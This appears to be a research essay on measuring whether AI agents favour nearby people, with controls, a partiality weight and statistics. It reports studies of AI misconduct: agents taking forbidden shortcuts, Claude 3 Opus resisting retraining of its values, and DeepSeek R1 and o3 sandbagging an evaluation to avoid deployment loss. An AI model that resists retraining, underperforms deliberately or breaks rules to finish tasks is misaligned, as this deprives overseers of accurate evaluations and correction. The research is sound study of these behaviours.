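### No future dealings

An agent might favour people nearby because it expects to deal with them again. Suppose the near clinic offers only the truck, so that an impartial agent values the near trip at 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00 and the far trip at 0.88. To remove this reason, the tester says that the depot will close after this shipment, that the doses will travel in plain boxes so neither clinic will learn who sent them, and that nobody will lend the agent anything. The impartial agent now values the near trip at 0.80 and switches to the far district. The partial agent values the near trip at 1.04 and still chooses it.

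This manipulation depends heavily on the agent believing it. Few dealings in ordinary life are certain to be the last, and secrets get out. An agent that still thinks it has a 50% chance of getting the truck would value the near trip at 0.90, so it would keep going near even if it were impartial. Sidgwick's point about returned favours also applies beyond any particular clinic. If others hear that the agent dropped a regular partner on its last day, they may be less willing to help their own partners, so the choice has to stay secret from outsiders as well.

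Closing the depot doesn't remove reasons that come from past dealings. If the near clinic lent the agent a truck last month, the agent may send it medicine out of gratitude or to keep a promise. The tester can choose a clinic with no such history, or decide beforehand whether gratitude counts as partiality.

### A change in who is near

The last manipulation changes who is near while holding needs and information constant. In an example with two districts, A and B, deliveries to either succeed with probability 0.8 but do 1.1 times as much good in B as in A. The agent's depot is in A for half the trials and in B for the other half, while the reports and delivery chances stay the same.

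The impartial agent sends the medicine to B wherever its depot is. The partial agent sends it to the district where its depot is. From A, it compares 1.04 for A with 0.88 for B and chooses A, and from B it chooses B. A cached policy might match either agent or neither, depending on what it has learned. "Send to the nearest district" produces the same choices as partiality, while "send to A" produces A every time.

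Choosing A every time can also reflect terminal partiality towards particular people. A father whose daughter moves abroad doesn't usually transfer his affection to a neighbour's child. What the tester should change therefore depends on the kind of closeness. Moving a depot changes physical distance but leaves existing relationships intact. A tester can also reassign people to new groups, or an AI agent to a new team, but can't reassign family ties.

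The weakness is that an agent usually knows more about what is nearby. An agent based in B may see B's patients queuing and hear about shortages that are missing from the written reports. The tester would need to restrict the agent to those reports in both halves of the experiment, which makes its situation less natural.

### Controls

An agent might change its behaviour after one of these manipulations because it is reacting to the new wording. Each manipulation therefore needs a control version with an irrelevant change of similar length and prominence. If the test version adds two sentences saying that a flood has damaged the near road, the control could add two saying that the council has renamed it. An agent that chooses to help the distant people in both versions was not responding to the lower chance of delivery.

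This control is especially important for language models. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave five models seven standard economic games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. They varied the framing and style of each game but kept the payoffs the same. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict choices from the payoffs under some framings, and applied it to a new framing. It often predicted worse than a model fitted to the new framing itself, so the wording was affecting choices. Step-by-step reasoning made behaviour more consistent on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, did better than the others. The five models, which also included GPT-4.1-nano and two versions of Llama 3.1, are well behind the best current ones. Newer models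 may be steadier, but a tester can't assume that they are.

An added sentence can also change more than the tester intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. When the prompt added that the user already knew how to make the item, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to gain this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the new sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Similarly, an agent told that "the near clinic has no truck to lend" might infer that the clinic is poor and needs more help.

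The tester should also run a reversed case, in which helping those nearby is again the better choice. If the near road is flooded in the test version, the far road should be flooded in the reversed version, with a description of the same length. An agent that follows the wider aim will go back to helping those nearby. One that still helps those far away may have guessed that the tester wants it to help strangers, or may avoid its usual choice whenever the text mentions a flood.

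If the agent still favours those nearby after the reason for doing so is removed, the cause needs checking too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an agent's decision into its beliefs about the situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns both into an action. Any of these could explain the favouritism. If the agent says after choosing that the near road is still open, it probably missed or disbelieved the change. If it correctly reports the flood but still chose to help those nearby, it could be partial to them or following a cached policy.

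### Predictions

The table assumes that each agent understands the situation and that no reason to help those nearby remains except where stated. The cached policy is "send to the nearest district".

| Situation | Instrumental agent (ω = 1) | Terminally partial agent (ω = 1.3) | Cached policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, near delivery more likely to succeed | Near | Near | Near |
| Equal information and control | No preference | Near | Near |
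| Far help 1.1 times as good | Far | Near | Near |
| Far help twice as good | Far | Far | Near |
| Fixed total, no cost | No preference | Near | Near |
| Fixed total, 5% of near doses lost | Far | Near | Near |
| Truck on offer, far help 1.1 times as good | Near | Near | Near |
| Same, with future dealings removed | Far | Near | Near |
| Depot moves between A and B, B slightly better | B both times | Whichever is near | Whichever is near |
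| Baseline with an irrelevant change | Near | Near | Near |
| Reversed case | Near | Near | Near |

The partial agent and the cached policy differ in only one row, where helping far away does twice as much good as helping nearby. That advantage might not be enough to tell them apart, because an agent with an ω of 3 would still help nearby. The tester may have to increase the advantage until helping nearby achieves almost nothing.

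### Removing usefulness in practice

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a control of this type on AI agents, though it was not designed to study favouritism. Ten language models attempted seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it. Each task had eight versions, most of which changed a single factor, such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut or whether the agent was being watched. Each model attempted every version of every task three times, for 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all.

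The important comparison for a test of local focus is between two versions that both permitted the shortcut, which helped complete the task in only one of them. Agents used the shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and about 1 when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. They used a useful but forbidden shortcut in only 4 of 210 runs, so comparing that version with the permitted but useless one would have mixed the effects of permission and usefulness and made usefulness look much less important. Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect, raising use of the forbidden shortcut from 4 runs to 37.

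These results suggest that the agents mostly took the shortcut as a means of finishing the task. Agents that valued it for its own sake, or took it out of habit, should have kept using it when it was useless. Stressing that the task was critical didn't change the rate, which is some evidence that the agents weren't responding to just any change in the text. But that comparison started from only 4 runs in 210, so it would have missed any drop and many small increases. Across all versions, two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts, so the average may not describe the other eight models well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that they recorded behaviour rather than hidden goals, and that their matched versions don't rule out every other cause.

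A behaviour can also continue when it no longer seems useful. Researchers found that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, acted to protect its values from retraining even when no later consequences were at stake. This suggests that it partly valued keeping them as an end in itself.

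## How to measure the remaining favouritism

After removing the instrumental reasons for helping those nearby, a tester can express any remaining favouritism as a number, the partiality weight ω. A single choice only bounds ω, so the tester has to vary the terms of the choice to estimate it.

### The switching point

Suppose a delivery to the near district always succeeds with probability 0.6, a delivered shipment does equal good in either district, and the tester raises the chance of a far delivery in steps from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent should go near as long as ω × 0.6 is more than p(far). At the switching point the two sides are equal, so

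ω = p(far) at the switching point / 0.6

An impartial agent switches when p(far) reaches 0.6. One that switches at 0.78 has an ω of 1.3. Because p(far) can't exceed 1, this series can't measure an ω above about 1.67. Testing an agent that still goes near at the top of the range requires a second series with a lower chance of near delivery. Lowering that chance to 0.2 raises the limit to 5.

An advantage of varying the chance of delivery rather than the number of doses is that the agent's attitudes to risk and shipment size cancel out. Each shipment arrives whole or not at all, so these attitudes affect both sides of the comparison equally.

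Psychologists use similar methods on animals. They raise the number of responses an animal must make for a reward until it gives up, or make the better of two rewards harder to reach until the animal is indifferent between them. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to AI agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick fruit for a short one that couldn't reach it, and widening the desert between two patches of fruit made helping a greater sacrifice. Agents whose training reward included the other agent's welfare made greater sacrifices to help than more self-interested agents did.

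The helper bore the downside there, whereas the far patients bear it in the medicine example. But a warning from Mao and colleagues applies to both. An agent may persist because it is insensitive to downsides of every kind, so the tester should also measure its response to them in a neutral task. For local focus, a suitable control repeats the same series of choices with two equally distant districts. If the agent ignores the odds there too, its persistence in the original test isn't evidence that it favours nearness.

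### Separating partiality from random choice

Real agents rarely switch cleanly at one point. A logistic model allows for this by predicting the log-odds of going near, which is the logarithm of the chance of going near divided by the chance of going far:

log-odds of near = k × [ln ω + ln p(near) − ln p(far)]

The number k measures how sharply the agent responds to the terms. With a high k, it nearly always takes the option it values more, and with a k of 0, the terms make no difference. At the switching point the term in brackets is 0, so the agent chooses the near option half the time whatever its k. Partiality shifts the curve sideways, and randomness flattens it around the switching point.

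The data in this table are invented. Each agent faces 100 independent cases at each step, with the chance of a near delivery fixed at 0.6. The first five rows give the number of near choices.

| Chance of far delivery | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 63 | 97 |
| 0.6 | 93 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 39 | 97 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 30 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 23 | 97 |
| Fitted k | 10.1 | 3.0 | About 0 |
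| Fitted ω | 1.30 | 1.00 | None |
| 95% interval for ω | 1.27 to 1.33 | 0.93 to 1.07 | None |

Agent A is partial but chooses consistently. Agent B is impartial, but its choices are erratic, and it makes more mistakes than A when the far district is clearly better. A tester who looked only at the row for 0.9 would therefore have thought B slightly more partial than A. Agent C barely responds to the odds, so it has no switching point in this range and the model can't produce a meaningful ω. It may be following a cached policy, or its ω may be too high for this series to measure.

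The order of the options can also produce what looks like partiality. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked option A whichever came first. When they raised the money to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice depended on the amount instead of the order. They concluded that language models often express indifference by always picking the same letter. This habit matters most near the switching point, where the agent is close to indifferent. A tester who always listed the near district first could mistake the habit for partiality, so the near district should come first in half the cases. The model fitted to the choices can also include a term for position. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) added one in *AI Revealed Preferences* after finding large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested.

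### Losses in transfer

Another way to measure ω builds on the fixed-total test. The tester allots 100 doses to the far district and lets the agent move as many as it likes to the near one, but 10 per cent of the doses it moves are lost. Only an agent with an ω above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, will move any.

For a loss of L, the threshold for ω is 1/(1 − L). The tester can find a range for ω by varying the loss. An agent that moves doses at a loss of 20 per cent but not at 25 per cent has an ω between 1.25 and 1.33.

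Here the agent has to act to favour its neighbours, so inertia can't be mistaken for partiality. But inertia can hide partiality if the agent tends to accept whatever allotment it is given. To check for this, the tester can start the doses in the near district and say that 10 per cent will spoil unless the agent sends all 100 to the far district. The possible results are still 90 good doses near or 100 far, so any difference in the agent's choices between the two versions comes from the starting point.

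### When doses do not do equal good

Both measures assume that every delivered dose does the same amount of good in either district, no matter how many have already arrived. If that is false, the estimate of ω can be badly wrong.

Suppose each district has 60 severely ill patients and many mildly ill ones. A dose does 1 unit of good for a severe case and 0.5 for a mild one, and clinics treat severe cases first. The far district starts with 100 doses and the near district with none, so 40 of the far district's doses would go to mild cases. An impartial agent will move those 40 to severe cases in the near district as long as fewer than half are lost. A tester who assumed equal benefits would estimate the agent's ω at about 2.

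An agent that favours the near district can also look impartial. If the near district had already treated all its severe cases and the far district hadn't, an agent with an ω of 1.3 would value a moved dose at 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, so it would leave the dose in the far district, where it does 1 unit of good.

The tester can prevent both errors by keeping stocks equal and including a surplus of equally ill patients, as in the fixed-total test. If that isn't possible, the tester has to estimate the benefit of each extra dose and use those estimates in the formula.

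### Single choices, divided allocations and real tasks

Single choices suit the logistic model best because a tester can run hundreds of them and each has a clear answer, but they are artificial.

Letting the agent split the shipment makes its choice harder to interpret. If the good done in each district rises with the logarithm of the number of doses, an agent with an ω of 1.3 will send 1.3/2.3 of the shipment, or about 57 doses in 100, to the near district. If every dose did the same amount of good, it would send all 100 there. The same split can imply very different values of ω, depending on how quickly the agent thinks returns diminish and whether it also values equality.

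Neither format shows what an agent does when its choice has consequences. Wang and colleagues argue that a more vivid description doesn't solve this, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley still faces a hypothetical question. In their own experiments, models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. Most models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

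A tester could borrow this design by having an agent choose a district and then plan the delivery there. The two plans would need to take equal work, or the agent might choose the near district just because its route is easier to plan. These tasks are slow and expensive, so the tester will usually have far fewer of them than single choices. A practical compromise is to estimate ω from single choices, then check in a smaller set of real tasks whether the agent behaves as that ω predicts.

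### Why stated preferences may not predict action

That check is necessary because an agent's answers about what it prefers may be a poor guide to what it does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then tested in separate conversations whether these rankings predicted what the models did. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't name the models.

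The models' preference rankings predicted their advice very well. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, it was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

The models' preferences predicted the quality of their work much less well. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to yes/no reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that involved using tools or solving hacking challenges, no model showed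 a significant effect. However, those tests used only ten recipients and five runs per task and recipient, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that don't guide action. The models they tested also did as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so the results might differ for a model that reasons more.

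What an agent says or chooses could exaggerate its partiality or hide it. An agent might say that the near district matters more but plan deliveries to both districts equally well. It might also choose the far district when asked and then plan that delivery carelessly. The tester should therefore measure the quality of the agent's work as well as its choices.

### A measure that depends on the question

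The best-known attempt to measure how language models weigh different groups is in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, ten times in each order, and fitted a utility to each outcome. For each group they then fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, and calculated how many people in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan.

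An exchange rate of this kind resembles ω, although neither country is close to GPT-4o in any obvious sense. If *a* differs between two groups, the rate also depends on the number of lives, so it is different for ten lives than for a thousand.

The results depended heavily on the question's wording. The original question described two observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A commenter in an online discussion reran the experiment with the released code, but rewrote the options so that each also stated who would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7, and its ratio for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9:1 to 1.4:1. The order of the groups didn't change.

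The commenter argued that the original question tests which news the model would rather hear, not whom it would save. News that someone has recovered from an illness also reveals that they were ill, which may be more surprising in one country than in another. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world and that the rewritten options describe different states, so their utilities needn't match. He added that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

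The rerun was informal and covered few models, but the rewritten question is better for testing local focus because ω concerns what an agent does when helping one group means not helping another. The options should make it explicit that the district the agent doesn't choose will get nothing.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this more systematically by giving five models choices among 50 outcomes. The choices appeared either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed between settings (average correlation 0.96). But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

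Mazeika and colleagues reported that utilities were stable across languages, typing errors and rephrased questions. This is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' finding, partly because they changed the task, not just the phrasing, and partly because correlations can stay high while exchange rates change a lot. An ω of 1.3 is small compared with a 2.47-fold shift. A tester should therefore estimate ω in several settings, report the range, and be wary of calling an agent partial if ω exceeds 1 in only one of them.

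### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether an agent goes near 50 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power), the number of independent cases needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

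Halving the difference to 5 percentage points raises this to about 1,560. The ω implied by a 10-point difference depends on k. An agent that chooses the near option 60 per cent of the time on equal terms has an ω of about 1.04 if it is as consistent as Agent A and about 1.14 if it is as erratic as Agent B.

The cases have to be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. If an agent misreads a scenario once, it will probably misread it again, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

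1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of cases.

With 40 scenarios, 10 answers to each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 answers are worth about 73 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to those 40 scenarios would be worth only 80. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, had 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. These were worth about 1,716 independent responses, so the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

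The tester therefore needs many scenarios with different illnesses, routes and places, not one template with the village names changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat related questions as a cluster. A simpler method is to average the answers to each version of a scenario and treat the difference between the matched versions as one observation.

### Showing that favouritism is absent

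If a test finds no significant favouritism, the agent may be impartial or the test may have been too small to detect it. To support a claim of no favouritism, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether ω is close enough to 1 for the difference not to matter.

The tester first sets a margin, for example by deciding how much lost good would be tolerable. An agent with an ω between 0.9 and 1.11 never gives up more than 10 per cent of the good it could have done, so a developer who accepts that loss might use those limits. The tester then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for ω. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the test supports equivalence at the 5 per cent level.

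Agent B's 90 per cent interval runs from 0.94 to 1.06, so B passes. With a stricter margin of 0.95 to 1.05, B would fail, but the result would be inconclusive and wouldn't show that B is partial. Conversely, in a very large test, an ω of 1.01 may differ significantly from 1 and still lie well inside the margin.

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data. A tester who saw B's interval first could choose limits of 0.93 and 1.07 so that B passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger effects but don't show that the remaining ones are negligible. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a better example. It used a margin of 5 percentage points, justified it by comparison with gaps of 30 to 48 points between groups of models, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 points.

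Equivalence tests can need more cases than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent picks the near option half the time in both conditions, and the tester wants to show that the true difference is under 10 percentage points. Doing so with 80 per cent power takes about 429 independent cases per condition. A formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives only 310, because it allows for the estimate missing the margin on only one side. With 310 cases, the real power would be about 60 per cent. A small true difference would raise the number of cases needed further.

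### Reading the result

To see how much favouritism a manipulation removed, the tester can estimate an apparent ω by fitting the same model at baseline without the instrumental reasons. If the near clinic's truck adds a quarter to the good of going near, an impartial agent has an apparent ω of 1.25, and an agent with a true ω of 1.3 has an apparent ω of about 1.63. The table compares the apparent ω with the estimate after the tester has removed every known instrumental reason to go near, using a margin of 0.9 to 1.11.

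| Favouritism | Estimate after removal | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | 90% interval wholly inside the margin | Instrumental local focus | Repeat in other settings |
| Shrinks | Lower than at baseline, but still above the margin | Partly instrumental, with partiality or a missed reason making up the rest | Look for reasons still in place |
| Persists, with a switching point | About the same as at baseline, and above the margin | Terminal partiality or a mistaken belief | Check what the agent believes about each option |
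| Persists, with no switching point | None, because k is about 0 | Cached policy or a very high ω | Improve the far option until going near achieves almost nothing |
| Reverses | Below the margin | Extra weight on the far, or a guess at what the tester wants | Run the reversed case |
| Unclear | Interval crosses a limit of the margin | No conclusion | Add independent scenarios |

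## What else can make favouritism persist

An agent whose ω stays above 1 after a tester has removed every known instrumental reason may be terminally partial. But it may also doubt what the tester told it, act from habit, follow an assigned role, misread its instructions or serve an aim that the tester overlooked. Caution about strangers and suspicion of a test can also keep ω above 1. The tester can check for each of these explanations by adding a condition in which that explanation would lead to a different choice than terminal partiality would.

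### Doubts about the new conditions

An impartial agent can look partial if it only partly believes that conditions have changed. Suppose the chance of a near delivery is 0.6, and the agent has long put the chance of a far delivery at 0.5. The tester announces higher far rates, but the agent accepts only 60 per cent of any announced rise. If the stated rate is s, the agent believes that the true rate is

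0.5 + 0.6 × (s − 0.5)

This reaches 0.6 when s is about 0.667. A tester who assumes that the agent accepts the stated rate will divide 0.667 by 0.6 and report an ω of 1.11, even though the agent gives nobody extra weight.

Repeating the test with other near rates can expose this kind of doubt. The table compares the doubter with an agent that believes everything and has a true ω of 1.11. It assumes that the doubter also accepts only 60 per cent of an announced fall.

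| Chance of near delivery | Doubter switches at a stated far rate of | Doubter's apparent ω | Partial agent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

The partial agent's ω is the same in every row, while the doubter's rises with the near rate and is below 1 in the first row. But an agent that marks down every stated far rate by 10 per cent would also have a constant apparent ω, of 1.11, so the tester also needs to measure belief directly.

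The simplest check is to ask the agent, before it chooses, how many of the next 100 far shipments it expects to arrive. An agent that doubts the stated rate of 0.667 would answer 60, and using 0.60 in the formula instead brings ω back to 1. But the agent may just repeat the tester's number.

A bet gives the agent a reason to answer truthfully. The agent chooses between a ticket that wins a prize if the next far shipment arrives and a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability. An agent that believes the stated 0.667 should prefer the shipment ticket until the known probability passes 0.667, whereas the doubter will switch at 0.6. The prize should favour neither district, so it could be extra doses for a third one.

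The tester can also show the agent the new conditions directly, for example by sending 60 empty boxes to the far district and letting the agent see that 40 arrive. As this evidence builds up, a doubter's apparent ω should move towards 1, while a partial agent's should stay where it is.

These checks have to cover each agent separately, because a group average can hide individuals who missed the change. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) taught students to press keys for coins. At first, pressing brought a reward 60 per cent of the time and waiting brought none. Later, waiting brought a reward 90 per cent of the time, so pressing became a mistake. After each block, the students rated how far pressing produced or prevented the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100.

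In the first experiment, the average rating for the most practised key fell from 47 to −26, which suggests that the group had noticed the change. But the later ratings had a standard deviation of 68, so opinions varied widely. In all three experiments, students who still thought that pressing helped were more likely to keep pressing. Molinero and colleagues concluded that these students were still pursuing the reward, although their behaviour looked like habit.

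### Habits that outlast their purpose

A cached policy can keep an agent helping its neighbours even when the agent knows that conditions have changed. Psychologists look for such habits using outcome devaluation, in which they make the result of an action worthless and see whether the animal still performs the action.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether they pressed or not. They then created an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. When both groups returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less. A second experiment, which mixed the two foods within each session, had the same result.

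The control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong, so the drop was not a general effect of acquiring one. Because the lever no longer delivered food, the rats could not learn during the test that pressing brought something unpleasant. They had to rely on what they already knew about the lever, so their pressing was at least partly aimed at the food.

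Sometimes an animal has to experience the loss of value before its behaviour changes. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking a sugar solution. The rats pressed less for sugar only if they had tasted it again before the test. Rescorla, however, found a drop in responding even without a second taste. The paper's own experiments may help to explain the disagreement. In these, rats performed two actions in sequence to get sugar. After the illness, they did less of the second action straight away, but did less of the first only if they had tasted the sugar again.

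An AI agent might likewise stop loading trucks for the near district but keep ordering supplies for it. A tester should therefore check the early steps of a plan as well as the last one, and let the agent see the new results before calling it partial.

To use devaluation in the medicine example, the tester announces that all the near patients have recovered, so doses sent there do no good. Neither clinic reports back during the test. An impartial agent and a terminally partial one will both stop supplying the near district, because a benefit of zero is still zero when given extra weight. Only an agent following a cached policy will keep sending medicine there, as some game-playing agents keep collecting keys they can no longer use. Devaluation can rule out a cached policy, but the tester still needs a switching point to distinguish partiality from impartiality.

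Long training readily produces habits in rats, but researchers have had trouble producing them in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. Molinero and colleagues added three more, with 50, 57 and 147 students. Over three days, the students practised one key far more than another, yet when pressing the keys became a mistake, they cut back on both about equally.

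Earlier studies found that many people kept working for a snack even after eating their fill. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. The researchers used money instead of food in a study of 107 students. The students pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold, then learned that gold would reduce their pay. Far fewer of them seemed to be acting from habit than in the snack studies, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

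Time pressure can uncover habits that people otherwise override. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised one set of responses and then had to switch to another. Participants made habitual errors when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. A rough equivalent for a language model is to compare its choices with and without step-by-step reasoning. Favouritism that appears only without reasoning is more likely to be a cached policy, although reasoning could also give the model time to work out what the tester wants.

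### Habits of prediction

An agent can also store something more flexible than a habitual action. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways of choosing. A "model-free" agent stores the value of each action. A "model-based" agent stores how each step leads to the next and calculates values afresh when it chooses. An agent using the successor representation, which falls between these two, stores where each action eventually tends to lead and combines this with the current rewards of those destinations.

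To distinguish them, the researchers had 58 people play 20 short games. In each game, the players learned two sequences of three images that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes. In "reward revaluation", the rewards at the two ends swapped places. In "transition revaluation", the rewards stayed where they were, but the middle images now led to the opposite ends. Both changes reversed which starting image was better. Finally, the players said which starting image they preferred.

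A model-free agent would ignore both changes, and a model-based agent would respond equally to both. An agent that relied entirely on the successor representation would respond only to the change in rewards. The players adjusted to both changes, but they adjusted more to the change in rewards and took longer to answer after the change in transitions. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with fresh planning. A second experiment, in which people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle, also supported this.

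In the medicine example, a change in how much good a dose does resembles reward revaluation, while a flood resembles transition revaluation. An impartial agent with stored predictions might respond to the change in benefit but not to the flood.

| Change | Partial agent (ω = 1.3) | Cached policy | Impartial agent with stored predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near patients all recover | Far | Near | Far |
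| Near road closes completely | Far | Near | Near |
| Roads equally good, far doses now do 1.1 times as much good | Near | Near | Far |

A tester who varied only the roads could mistake this third agent for a partial one. To tell them apart, the tester can estimate ω twice, once by varying the chance of delivery and once by varying the good each dose does. A partial agent's two estimates should agree. If the estimate based on delivery is much higher, the agent may be relying on an outdated idea of where its shipments end up. An agent that learned by trial and error is more likely to do this than a language model that has just read about the flood.

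### When a habit amounts to partiality

A habit that never updates and terminal partiality both leave the far patients without medicine, but they lead to different behaviour when the usual way of helping no longer works. Suppose the near road closes to trucks, and the agent learns that a boat it has never used could reach the near district with a probability of 0.45, while a far delivery has a probability of 0.5. An impartial agent sends the medicine far. An agent with an ω of 1.3 values the boat trip at 1.3 × 0.45 = 0.585, so it takes the boat. An agent with a habit of sending trucks to the near district has no reason to think of the boat.

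A partial agent would also have reason to protect its ability to help the near district, for example by setting aside fuel for later trips. If the favouritism were only a habit, a developer who corrected it in one setting might never see it again, whereas a partial agent could find new ways to favour its neighbours.

A very general habit would be harder to classify. If it led the agent to find boats, save fuel and trade near benefits against far ones at a steady rate, no behavioural test could distinguish it from an ω above 1. Calling it a habit would then be a claim about how the agent acquired the tendency or what produces it internally. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine how to divide an agent into its aims and its way of pursuing them. To predict what such an agent will do, the tester can treat it as terminally partial.

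### Assigned roles

An AI assistant may favour its user because its role requires it to. This assigned partiality looks like terminal partiality because the agent keeps favouring the near district after the far district becomes the better choice. Unlike terminal partiality, it should change when the assignment does.

The tester can assign the same agent to the near district in some cases and the far district in others. Suppose its ω for the near district is 1.95 under the first assignment and 0.87 under the second. If the assignment multiplies the weight on whichever district it names by some factor f, and the agent's own partiality is ω₀, then

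1.95 = f × ω₀ and 0.87 = ω₀ / f

The square root of the two estimates' product gives an ω₀ of about 1.3, and the square root of their ratio, first to second, gives an f of about 1.5. If the estimates had been 1.5 and 0.67, ω₀ would have been 1 and the assignment would have explained all the favouritism. A third set of cases with no assignment can check the assumption that both assignments are equally strong.

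Removing an assignment from the prompt may not remove its influence. Developers train assistants to serve whoever is giving them instructions, so a model may treat the person it is talking to as its client even if nobody has told it to. To avoid this, the tester could have the request come from a third party with no connection to either district.

### Unclear instructions

An agent may also favour those nearby because it thinks the user wants it to. The instruction "Keep our clinics supplied and do as much good as you can" could mean that the nearby clinics come first or that they are only one possible destination for supplies.

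In a 2026 post on designing tests of AI motives, Gerson and Aditya, who worked in the MATS research programme, show how much a misreading can matter. They rebuilt an earlier test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which a model answered arithmetic questions as part of an evaluation for deployment. The model also read a file stating that models scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed by further training. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, which looked like an attempt to protect itself.

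R1's written reasoning suggested another explanation. R1 often quoted the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", noted that high scores ruled out deployment, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya tried two clarified versions of the file. Both versions were longer and left out the reference to deployment. One also marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers. The other moved the passage to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it during evaluation.

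R1's rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent under the more effective clarification, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to 0. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behaviour. The evidence for confusion is strong, but the clarifications also made the consequences less prominent, and one of them told models to ignore the passage. Some of the drop could therefore have come from models overlooking the consequences or following that instruction. A version that clarified the user's wishes but kept the consequences prominent would help separate these explanations.

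Gerson and Aditya also warn against tests that give the model both an action and a justification for it. In one of their tests, a note from an earlier copy of the model told it to leave a file out of its report to avoid retraining. If the model complied, nobody could tell whether it cared about retraining or was just following the note. A test of local focus would have the same problem if the files included a former manager's reasons for always supplying the near clinic first, or if the agent could see other agents doing so and copy them.

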